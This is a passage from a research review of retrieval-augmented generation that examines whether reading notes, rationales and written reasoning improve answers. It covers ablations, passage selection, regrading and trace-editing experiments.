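| Passages only | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Passages and samples with short answers | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Passages and samples with rationales | 59.6 | 63.7 |

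Rationales added 2.6 points over short answers for both models and helped on all five sets. The gain was no smaller for the larger model, though it might have been if only weak models needed to write out their judgments. The samples with short answers already gave almost half of the total improvement over passages alone, so a comparison without them would overstate the benefit of rationales.

The short-answer prompt worked best with one sample and got worse with more, while the rationale prompt kept improving. When Wei and colleagues removed the samples and left only the instructions, Llama 3 8B still improved clearly on ASQA, scoring 3.1 points higher than with passages alone, but it gained only 0.7 points on PopQA.

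Both studies used the lenient scoring rule, which may account for part of these gains. When GPT-4o graded the answers to Natural Questions instead, the rationale prompt's lead over passages alone fell from 5.3 points to 3.1.

The prompt-only results are the best evidence so far that something useful happens at answer time. They do not establish that writing the judgment causes the gain, because a sample rationale also shows the model how to treat passages, and the model might follow that example without writing a rationale of its own. Researchers could test this by keeping the sample rationales in the prompt but having the model write only the answer.

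### Switching reasoning off in current models

In many recent models, users can switch the written reasoning, or thinking mode, on and off. Qwen3's training for this resembles hybrid training. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the developers fine-tuned the largest models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and the smaller models learned both modes from them. To switch thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section and the model responds directly after it. Comparing the two modes therefore tests the same weights with and without written reasoning, a control missing from Chain-of-Note. However, the reasoning is general and may not discuss each passage.

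In one such comparison, the model did best with reasoning switched off. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on German questions about the fictional world of a role-playing game. Without retrieval, it scored only 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it had to rely on the passages. A larger model graded the answers to 585 questions, each answerable from a single passage. The average was 3.90 without reasoning and 3.72 with Qwen3's usual reasoning.

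The grading model's bias toward short answers probably explains part of this difference. It gave the lowest score whenever an answer seemed to contradict the reference, so longer answers had more chances to be marked down. Answers written without reasoning were the shortest, at 64 words on average. Hauck and colleagues also had three experts rate answers to 30 harder questions that required several passages. On these, answers written with reasoning scored higher, at 3.01 compared with 2.78 without it. Thirty questions are too few to settle the matter, but reasoning may help more when a model has to combine passages than when it can copy from one.

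Reasoning usually helped in a broader test, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which asked models 700 questions answerable from a fan-written encyclopedia of the video game *Minecraft*. Thirteen of the models could run with thinking on or off. With the same retrieved passages, thinking raised accuracy in ten of them, lowered it in two and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 3.4 points. The two losses, both in Qwen3.5 models, probably came from responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, since accuracy on attempted questions rose in all thirteen models.

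Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, from 56.8% to 69.7%, mainly because it attempted 96.0% of the questions instead of 78.7%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed, so little of the gain came from better reading. The results for the six Qwen3 models are more informative. Thinking raised their average accuracy by about four points when they had passages and lowered it by about one when they didn't. Their gain therefore depended on having passages to read, as expected under the filtering view.

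Thakur and colleagues also asked 300 questions about features added to the game after their copy of the encyclopedia was made. The correct response was to say that the information was missing. Only five of the thirteen models did this more often with thinking on, although a model that uses its reasoning to recognise useless passages should. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. Some models concluded in their reasoning that an unfamiliar item did not exist.

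Averages can also hide answers that reasoning makes worse. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), Qwen3 models answered TriviaQA questions with and without thinking, and some answers that were correct without thinking were wrong with it.

Reasoning may be less useful once a model has been trained to search. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) found that thinking generally helped systems that use a model without further training, especially on multi-step questions. But Search-R1, which learns to search by reinforcement learning, scored slightly lower on average when trained with thinking on. It searched less often and wrote much longer reasoning, so its accuracy may have dropped because it found less evidence, not because it read the evidence badly.

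### Does reasoning make a model more robust?

A method can raise accuracy without making a model better at resisting distractors. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary the quality of the text as well as the reasoning. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thinking in a Crowd*, using 6,828 multiple-choice science questions and having Gemini 2.5 Pro write helpful, irrelevant and misleading texts for each one. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B.

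| Text added to the question | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 9.9 |
| One helpful text | 90.3 | 97.1 | 6.8 |
| One irrelevant text | 85.5 | 94.7 | 9.2 |
| One misleading text | 76.2 | 79.9 | 3.7 |
| Two misleading texts | 74.9 | 77.0 | 2.2 |

Thinking does not seem to filter out bad text, because it did not help most when the text was bad. The gain was about the same with an irrelevant text as with no text, and it shrank when the text was misleading. With two misleading texts, thinking made the other model, Hunyuan-7B, 1.1 points worse.

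Qwen3-8B was more accurate with thinking on than with thinking off, even when given misleading text, although the misleading text reduced its accuracy more with thinking on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm done by false information, but the model also had more accuracy to lose. Its reasoning helped it solve science problems, and helped less when it started from a false statement. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Chain-of-Note, where notes helped most when all the passages were bad. Those passages lacked the answer, whereas the misleading text given to Qwen3-8B contradicted the facts needed to find it.

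A model may also keep reasoning in writing after thinking is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that with thinking off, the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included some reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. When Lei and colleagues strictly instructed five models to give only the answer, the share of responses that complied rose from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions changed little.

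Lei and colleagues did not study retrieval, but most retrieval tests use open-ended questions. Testing a model with thinking on and off may therefore only compare long written reasoning with short, which would understate how much the writing contributes. Jedidi and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the score immediately after the inserted sentence, before the model could write anything else.

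## Is it the content of the judgment that helps, or passage selection, training text or scoring?

The gains may come from training text, passage selection or lenient scoring rather than from the judgments themselves. Writing a note also repeats part of the evidence, which could help even if the note contained no verdict.

### Rationales written without the passages

In the full InstructRAG method, Llama 3 8B writes each training rationale from the question, the passages and the correct answer. When Wei and colleagues left out the passages, the model had to explain the correct answer from its own knowledge. It could write that the Eiffel Tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889, but it could not dismiss the height passage, which it had not seen. When they left out the answer instead, the model had to work one out from the passages.

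They also tried replacing the model that wrote the rationales with a template. A program listed the passages that contained the answer string as relevant, or stated that none were, and then gave the answer, always in the same wording. Another version used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write the rationales. In every version, the model that learned from the rationales still had the passages in its input.

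| Training target | PopQA | Gain over baseline | ASQA | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer (direct-answer baseline) | 61.0 | – | 43.8 | – |
| Full rationale | 66.2 | +5.2 | 47.6 | +3.8 |
| Rationale written without the answer | 65.2 | +4.2 | 46.4 | +2.6 |
| Rationale written without the passages | 64.5 | +3.5 | 45.2 | +1.4 |
| Template | 59.6 | −1.4 | 46.3 | +2.5 |
| Full rationale from the 70B model | 67.0 | +6.0 | 49.1 | +5.3 |

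Rationales written without the passages kept about two thirds of the gain on PopQA and just over a third on ASQA. This training text contained no judgments of the passages, so such judgments cannot explain this part of the gain. The model may have learned to write out relevant facts before answering, which would also fit its better results on programming problems. Writing the rationales with the passages in view added 1.7 points on PopQA and 2.4 on ASQA. These differences are small (1.7 points is about 24 of PopQA's 1,399 questions), and the scores come without margins of error.

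Training on rationales written without the answer kept about four fifths of the gain on PopQA and two thirds on ASQA. Many of these rationales probably reached a wrong answer, since the model that wrote them answers only 62.3% of PopQA's test questions correctly when given the passages. The model trained on them still scored 65.2%. One argument for the after-the-fact view is that InstructRAG teaches a model to fit explanations to a known answer. That argument is weaker because most of the gain remained without a known answer.

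The template results suggest that naming the relevant passages is not enough, at least on PopQA, where the template did worse than bare answers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to string matching. A passage about the 1889 World's Fair contains "1889" even if it never mentions the tower, so the template would mark it as relevant. But the template also lacks explanations, so its low score could come from wrong labels or from missing reasoning. Filling the same template with accurate labels would separate these two causes. On ASQA, the template did better than rationales written without the passages, so results on the two test sets point to different parts of a rationale as more important.

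Writing the rationales with the passages in view mattered even less when the rationales served as samples in the prompt. Samples written without the passages gave 64.1% on PopQA and 44.3% on ASQA, almost the same as full rationales (64.2% and 44.7%). Samples with short answers gave 63.1% and 42.6%. A simple explanation is that Wei and colleagues, to save memory, showed only the sample questions and rationales, not the sample passages. The model could not check whether a sample judgment was accurate, so it could only imitate how the rationale was written.

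In another test, the model answered PopQA questions much better when given sample rationales from ASQA than when given samples from PopQA itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that the ASQA samples worked like examples of step-by-step reasoning because they answer an ambiguous question from several angles. The samples may also have taught the model to mention more possible answers.

### Training on the wrong evidence

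A more direct way to test whether the content of a judgment matters is to train models on wrong judgments. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models to identify the type of question, name the fact or passage that answers it, and then give the answer. One version of the training data named the right evidence, while another gave the wrong question type and the wrong evidence but kept the correct answer.

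The three test sets are CoTemp QA, which asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO QA, which consists of real searches with web passages, and bAbI, which has short artificial reasoning puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Answer only | Right evidence, then answer | Wrong evidence, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
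| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on the right evidence beat training on the wrong evidence in only four of the seven comparisons, and beat training on answers alone in two. One of those two wins was by just 0.3 points. The other was on MARCO QA, where Qwen3-1.7B scored so low after answer-only training that it probably had trouble with the answer format.

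One CoTemp question was who else employed a man while he was working for a university in 1965 and 1966. The smaller Llama model, trained on wrong evidence, wrote a note citing a job he had held in February 1959, but then correctly named a museum where he had worked from 1964 to 1975. The model must have found the museum in the input without relying on its note.

This process trained the models to ignore their notes, since following them would have led to wrong answers. The experiment shows that a model can answer well after a bad judgment, but a model trained on sound judgments may still rely on them. The models are also small, and the larger Llama did somewhat better with the right evidence than with the wrong.

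The kind of note also seems to matter. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) compared several note-writing instructions in a system that trains models with rewards. Notes that picked out supporting evidence worked best, followed by plain summaries and then no notes. Strictly enforcing summaries was worse than using no notes, apparently because it made training unstable. Because different instructions also lead to different training, this ranking does not separate how much a note helps at answer time from what the model learned by practising it.

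### What remains after regrading

InstructRAG's main results rely on the lenient string-matching rule. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers to Natural Questions instead, every score rose.

| Method | String matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only, no training | 56.8 | 64.5 |
| Direct-answer baseline | 56.6 | 65.1 |
| Sample rationales in the prompt | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuned on rationales | 65.7 | 69.7 |

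Regrading raised the direct-answer baseline's score by 8.5 points but raised the score of the model trained on rationales by only 4.0, so that model's lead fell from 9.1 points to 4.6. If the reference answer is "Donald J. Trump", the short output "Donald Trump" fails the string test, while a rationale that discusses him for several sentences may include his full name somewhere. About half of the original lead on this test set therefore came from the scoring rule.

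The other half of the gain, 4.6 points, is unlikely to be chance, since it amounts to about 166 of the 3,610 questions. Even the untrained model with sample rationales in its prompt scored 2.5 points higher than the direct-answer baseline. But regrading cannot show whether the remaining gain comes from the judgments, from explaining answers in general, or from other effects of the training text.

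GPT-4o may also grade rationales and bare answers differently. Wei and colleagues print an example in which it rejected the Catherine Tishem rationale for contradicting itself, although the final answer, Norwich, was correct and would have passed on its own. If such cases were common in the regrading, the 4.6 points would understate the rationale model's lead. A persuasive explanation could have the opposite effect by leading GPT-4o to accept a wrong answer. Grading only the final answer of each rationale would avoid both problems.

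The regrading covered only Natural Questions, where the original lead was largest. The comparisons of training text used string matching on PopQA and ASQA, the two datasets for which the researchers told the model to include every correct answer in its rationale. A model that learns to list several possible answers has more chances of a match. This may explain part of the gain from rationales written without the passages. It would also fit the template's poor score on PopQA, because the template lengthens the output without leading the model to discuss other possible answers.

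### Choosing passages without showing the judgment

A judgment that the answering model never reads can still help by determining which passages the model receives. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by keeping the questions, candidate passages, answering model and prompt the same and varying only how the system chose among the candidates.

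In the simplest method, a language model scored the relevance of each passage from 0 to 5, then answered using the passages with the highest scores. It also wrote a short rationale for each score, but its input for answering did not include the rationales. The unfiltered baseline used the first passages on the original list. The model had no further training, so better training text cannot explain the results.

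One of the tests, CONFLICTS, has questions whose web search results may contradict each other. The table shows accuracy on 237 of these questions by the number of passages the answering model received.

| Passages received | Mistral-7B, unfiltered | Mistral-7B, chosen by score | Gain | Llama-3.1-70B, unfiltered | Llama-3.1-70B, chosen by score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 56.1 | 63.7 | +7.6 | 59.9 | 71.3 | +11.4 |
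| Five | 65.8 | 63.7 | −2.1 | 69.6 | 76.4 | +6.8 |
| Ten | 69.2 | 70.5 | +1.3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | +2.1 |

The gains were largest with three passages. With ten, both gains were within the margin of error. Almost every list fitted in full, so the scores could change only the order of the passages. For both models, ten unfiltered passages worked better than the best three. On this test, selection seems to have helped mainly by making good use of limited space rather than by keeping bad passages out.

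The order of the passages did not explain the gain. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B scored 32.6% with five unfiltered passages and 33.8% with the five highest-scoring ones, best first. When Lee and colleagues put the same five back in their original order, the model scored 36.2%.

More elaborate judgments did not clearly improve the answers. The researchers tried averaging three scores for each passage and adding judges that looked for inconsistencies and conflicts, which took two to three times as many assessment calls as a single relevance score. The judgments did not need to be written either, since two small rerankers that output only a score performed about as well overall as the language model. With five passages on CONFLICTS, Mistral-7B reached 68.4% using the smaller reranker, which has 33 million parameters.

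Assessment did not always help. Mistral-7B did slightly worse with it on CONFLICTS when given five passages. Qwen3-8B fell from 14.6% to 14.2% on RAMDocs, a set that mixes misinformation with passages about different people or things of the same name. Across five models and three test sets, with five passages, only five of the fifteen comparisons showed a gain clearly distinguishable from zero. The average gain across models was 3.3 points on CONFLICTS, 2.7 on Natural Questions and 1.0 on RAMDocs. There was less to gain on RAMDocs because a correct passage already came first for 476 of its 500 questions.

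False passages remained a problem. Lee and colleagues mixed the genuine evidence for each of 500 TriviaQA questions with five distractors, which were either passages from other questions or invented passages supporting a wrong answer. Relevance scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2% with the unrelated passages, and from 41.6% to 47.8% with the false ones. The gains were similar, but accuracy was still about 30 points lower with the false passages, which, like the 1899 passage, could receive high relevance scores.

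These results matter most for systems that drop passages, such as Verbal-R3 and Corrective RAG. Such a system can improve its answers just by choosing better passages, even if nothing the judge writes reaches the answering model. Self-RAG also benefits partly from selection, since it chooses among answers that each come from a different passage. To show that the text of a judgment helps, researchers have to compare systems that select the same passages. Verbal-R3 made this comparison, and the written comments helped modestly.

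Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG give the model every passage, so this kind of selection cannot explain their gains. A note might still draw the model's attention to some passages and away from others, but Lee and colleagues did not test that. In their closest condition, the answering model received ten passages, nearly all of those available, and assessment added little, but the model had no notes to read.

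### Repeating the evidence

Chain-of-Note improved answers even when there was no bad passage to reject. A note also repeats part of the evidence just before the model answers, and repetition can help without any judgment. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), models that answered without written reasoning were given the entire prompt twice. This clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and clearly lowered it in none.

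The likely reason is that a model processes its input from left to right, so if the question comes last, the model can't use it when processing the earlier text. The gains from repetition were larger when the answer options came before the question than after it. InstructRAG's prompt also puts the passages before the question, so writing a rationale may help partly because the model goes over the passages again after processing the question.

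Repeating only the useful parts may be enough. *PARTREP* (2026) describes a method that repeats a small selection of the prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method came close to the gain of about 1.6 points from repeating everything, and it also helped on some tests where full repetition lowered scores. Replacing the prompt with a summary worked less well than keeping it and adding the selected parts. This may be why paraphrases did not help in the Verbal-R3 experiments, where they replaced the original passages. A reading note that repeats a key sentence leaves the original passage available.

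In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) compared repetition with organising the facts and with instructions for weighing them. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which sources could disagree, for example about which cabinet held a binder. In the main comparison, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped these records and measured how much the model's choices changed. A score of 100 means the model always sided with the source that had the better record, and 0 means the records made no difference.

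Models often recognised the better record without using it. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-27B identified the more reliable source about 99% of the time, but swapping the records changed its choices by only about one point. The researchers then added one of four texts just before the final question: irrelevant material, the relevant facts in prose, the same facts in a ledger organised by source, or the ledger with a general rule. The rule told the model to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the timing of events.

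| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighing rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models take more account of the sources' records, although it added no new information. Organising the facts in a ledger made no clear difference. The weighing rule had the largest effect, adding 39.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 for Qwen3.6-27B. If reading notes work in a similar way, repeating what each passage contains may help, but explaining how to weigh conflicting passages may help more. For the 1889 and 1899 passages, this would mean noting which source is more reliable as well as which year each one gives.

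Adding irrelevant text also changed how much the order of the reports affected the models' choices. For Qwen3.5-27B, order shifted choices by 41.8 points with the original prompt, 16.0 with irrelevant text added and 6.6 with the facts restated. For the 9-billion-parameter model, irrelevant text increased the shift from 16.7 to 34.9 points. A study that compares answers with and without notes therefore also needs to test irrelevant text of the same length, because any difference may come from the extra text rather than the notes' content.

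The comparison with reading notes is limited because the researchers wrote the added text. It was accurate and complete, whereas a model's own notes may contain mistakes. The disputed cases also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured what influenced the models but couldn't show whether they became more accurate. When a trusted record settled the dispute, all three models were right every time, with or without the added text.

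Some models may not need the facts restated. With the original prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 100 on the 300 most tightly controlled cases, meaning it always sided with the source that had the better record. But not all newer models do this. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0 on the same cases, although it could identify the better source 99.5% of the time.

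## Does the answer change when the judgment is edited?

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a judgment by editing the judgment and having the model answer again with the same question and passages. If the model uses the judgment to reach its answer, changing the judgment should change the answer. An edit keeps the amount of text about the same, whereas removing the judgment also removes text that may have helped the model regardless of what it said.

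Suppose a model trained on notes writes that the first of three passages gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. A researcher replaces this note with "The first passage is irrelevant" but leaves all three passages in the input. If the model relies on its notes, it should now answer "1899", the only date they still contain, or "unknown". If it still answers "1889", it did not get the year from the notes.

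Editing the conclusion is a different test from editing the notes. A Chain-of-Note output ends with a sentence such as "Based on this information, the answer is 1889." If the researcher changes that date to 1899, the model can copy it into its answer without using the notes.

### Swapping the reasoning

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, split reasoning and answering into two stages. A model first wrote a trace, its step-by-step reasoning about a question and some passages. The researchers saved the trace and gave it back to the model, whole or altered, when it answered. They could also change the passages between the two stages. They tested eight models, most of them small, on HotpotQA and Musique.

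The table gives exact match for Qwen3-14B, in percent, when each stage received either the gold passages or only distractors.

| Passages when writing the trace | Passages when answering | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | 56.0 | 48.3 |
| Gold | Distractors | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| Distractors | Gold | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Distractors | Distractors | 10.4 | 2.7 |

On HotpotQA, replacing gold passages with distractors had a direct effect of −3.5 points and a mediated effect of −43.3 points. Even with the gold passages in its input, the model did about as badly with a trace based on distractors as when it reasoned and answered from the question alone (14.0% and 3.9%).

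In other runs, the model had all the passages at both stages, and the researchers altered only the trace.

| Trace supplied | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | Musique, 4B | Musique, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| About half the steps, chosen at random | 46.8 | 50.5 | 27.7 | 34.1 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
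| No trace | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The last line alone worked almost as well as the full trace, and removing only that line lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Li, Shi and Li conclude that the last line provides most of the trace's benefit. The 4B model's results on HotpotQA fit this conclusion, since it did barely better without the last line than without any trace. But the 14B model kept about two thirds of the trace's benefit without the last line, so its earlier steps must have contained much of the same information. Those steps may simply have stated the answer too.

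Giving the model a trace from an unrelated question was far worse than giving it no trace. Although it had every passage it needed, it scored lower than it did with neither passages nor a trace, presumably because it adopted the conclusion of the unrelated trace.

Smaller edits support the same conclusion. For questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of a distractor. This made 39.9% to 63.6% of the answers wrong, depending on the test and the size of the Qwen3 model. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5.4% to 16.3% wrong. Paraphrasing the trace, which serves as a control, made fewer than 5% wrong, so rewording alone has little effect.

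### When the trace contradicts the passages

Li, Shi and Li also tested which answer the model gives when the trace and the passages conflict. They changed the answer throughout the gold passages, for example by giving the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. The model wrote one trace from the original passages and one from the edited passages. The researchers then paired each trace with the other version of the passages and had the model answer.

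They compared two ways of answering. In continuation, the passages come first, the trace fills the model's own thinking section, and the answer follows immediately. In a separate request, the model receives the trace in the user's message, followed by the passages. The table shows how often the answer followed the passages when the trace contradicted them, and how many points of accuracy the model lost without the trace when the two agreed.

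| Test and model | Followed the passages, continuation | Followed the passages, separate request | Loss without trace, continuation | Loss without trace, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Musique, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
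| Musique, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Musique, Qwen3-14B | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

A removal test would have shown similar reliance on the trace in both settings. Only the conflict test showed that the models repeated the trace's conclusion most of the time when they continued from it, but usually followed the passages when answering in a separate request.

Much of the difference came from the order of the text. When the researchers put the passages before the trace in the separate request, Gemma4-E4B followed the passages in 37.8% of HotpotQA conflicts, down from 74.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%.

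Qwen3-14B did no better when told to check the trace against the passages and follow the passages if they disagreed. It followed the passages in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts with this instruction and 14.1% without it. Letting the model write new reasoning, with the old trace labelled as possibly outdated notes, raised the figure to 86.6%. The model apparently had to write a new conclusion before it stopped following the one in the trace.

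What the models already knew probably affected the results too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that gave its answers in a separate request, followed the trace in 16.1% of conflicts when the trace gave the invented answer, but in 54.4% when it gave the real one. An edited note may therefore have less influence on a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's opening date, which many models know, than on its answer about an obscure fact.

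### Editing checklists and other structures

In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues edited structured judgments, from which a fixed rule gives the final output. They tested twelve models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters on four tasks:

- RiceChem: the model marks checklist items about a student's chemistry answer true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
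- AVeriTeC: the model answers yes-or-no questions about the evidence for a claim, then calls the claim supported or refuted.
- TabFact: the model writes a formal query to check a claim against a table, then gives the query's result.
- CRUXEval: the model lists the values of a program's variables at each step, then gives the program's output.

The researchers replaced the model's structure with the correct one if it was wrong, and otherwise introduced an error, such as flipping a checklist item or changing a variable's value. The model then wrote only the final output, with the original input still available. In one example, a checklist with seven true items led to a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly gave a 6.

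The table shows how often the output matched the structure, averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Matched the model's own structure | Matched the edited structure | Matched both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last. But the last column can never exceed the first, and random slips in applying the rule would also produce a drop. The model does make such slips, as in another printed example where it marked four items true and gave a grade of 6.

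Comparing the first two columns is fairer. On RiceChem, the models followed edited checklists almost as often as their own, and on TabFact they followed edited queries more often. The clear declines were on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. Without a checklist, the models judged AVeriTeC claims with an average accuracy of 82%. On CRUXEval, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own list of values 74% of the time but the edited list only 17% of the time. It probably worked out the result from the program's code, which was still in the input.

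The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. If the same holds for reading notes, a user who corrects a bad note may not correct the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because corrections were made only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

Stronger instructions had mixed results. The strongest instruction was to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. With this instruction, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 27% to 17% on RiceChem and rose from 26% to 35% on AVeriTeC. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer outputs that followed edited structures worked better on RiceChem, where the share reached 73%, but left the share on AVeriTeC almost unchanged at 29%.

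The gap nearly closed when the model passed its structure to a program that applied the rule. In most combinations of eight models and four tasks, the difference between matching the original structure and matching both times fell below 3 percentage points. Somov and colleagues infer that many of the earlier failures were errors in applying the rule. However, the model now only had to copy the structure into the tool call. The program guarantees that the judgment affects the result, as Self-RAG's scoring formula does, so this result does not show that an answer written by the model would depend on the judgment.

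### The copying objection

A model may follow edited reasoning only because it copies an answer stated at the end. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with school maths problems whose worked solutions end in a line such as "The answer is 24". Introducing errors into the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Without this second test, one might have concluded that the last third contained the important reasoning.

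Garcia then varied the correctness of the reasoning and of the stated answer separately, using 300 problems for each combination.

| Reasoning | Stated answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The stated answer mattered much more than the steps before it, though the steps also helped. In a further test with the steps but no answer line, accuracy was 58%, compared with 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added a wrong answer line to the same steps, the model gave that answer 87% of the time.

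The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it came last, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. Larger models followed the wrong answer line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%.

Copying the last line may therefore not fully explain the results of Li, Shi and Li, whose 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still followed the contradictory trace in 65.6% of HotpotQA conflicts. The whole trace supported its conclusion in their test, whereas correct steps contradicted the wrong last line in Garcia's. A model that used the whole trace would thus be more likely to follow its conclusion in their test than in Garcia's.

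### Which controls the studies have

Garcia recommends three controls. The first is to check that the model does better with the reasoning than with the question alone. The second is to record where the reasoning states the answer, then repeat the test with that statement removed. The third is to introduce errors at the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning. Ai, He and Guo (2026) use a similar control in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, inserting a wrong answer at each of these three places.

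The first control helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), corrupting the written reasoning of 14 models on medical questions left their accuracy almost unchanged. But the models had been no more accurate when prompted to reason than when answering directly, so they had little need for the written reasoning.

Li, Shi and Li ran the first control and part of the second. They measured accuracy without a trace, and they removed the last line in the tests where trace and passages agreed. They did not remove it in the conflict tests, for which they had deliberately kept only traces that stated an answer. The conflict tests therefore show that a model often follows a written conclusion over the passages, but they do not show that it follows the assessment of evidence behind that conclusion. Li, Shi and Li also deleted steps,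 but did not systematically place errors at different positions.

Somov and colleagues answer the copying objection better, because the structures they edit stop before the final output. A RiceChem checklist does not contain the grade, so the model has to count the items, and AVeriTeC's list of answers does not contain the verdict. The structure and the output are less clearly separated in the other two tasks, because TabFact queries end in "=True" or "=False" and a CRUXEval list may include the value that the program returns. The researchers also measured accuracy without the structures, but their main results do not separate edits by position.

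Both studies made the model answer immediately after the edited text. In the earlier test by Lanham and colleagues, the model continued reasoning after the inserted mistake and could correct it. An unchanged answer in that test could mean either that the reasoning did not affect the answer or that the model had corrected the mistake.

### Editing rationales about passages

*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tests a setup closer to InstructRAG's. One call to a DeepSeek model produced an answer and a rationale from retrieved passages. A second call received the passages, the answer and the rationale, then gave a final answer and judged whether the evidence supported it. Zhang and Wu changed only the rationale, on 400 questions from HotpotQA, Musique and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

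Corrupting the rationale changed some answers, but most stayed the same. Swapping in a wrong name, date or other detail changed 2% to 15% of final answers, depending on the test set, and rewriting the rationale to imply a different answer changed 9% to 30%. Paraphrasing it changed at most 1% on any test set. The second call could repeat the answer it had received, so Zhang and Wu also left that answer out for 100 HotpotQA questions. The two kinds of corruption then changed 13% and 22% of answers, compared with 3% for paraphrases.

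Corrupted rationales changed the judgment of support much more often, in 34% to 55% of cases, usually without changing the answer. The prompt told the model to check the rationale, and without that instruction the range was 10% to 22%. When Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately, the model still considered most answers supported but rejected most of the corrupted rationales. A support label can therefore reflect the quality of the rationale as well as the evidence for the answer.

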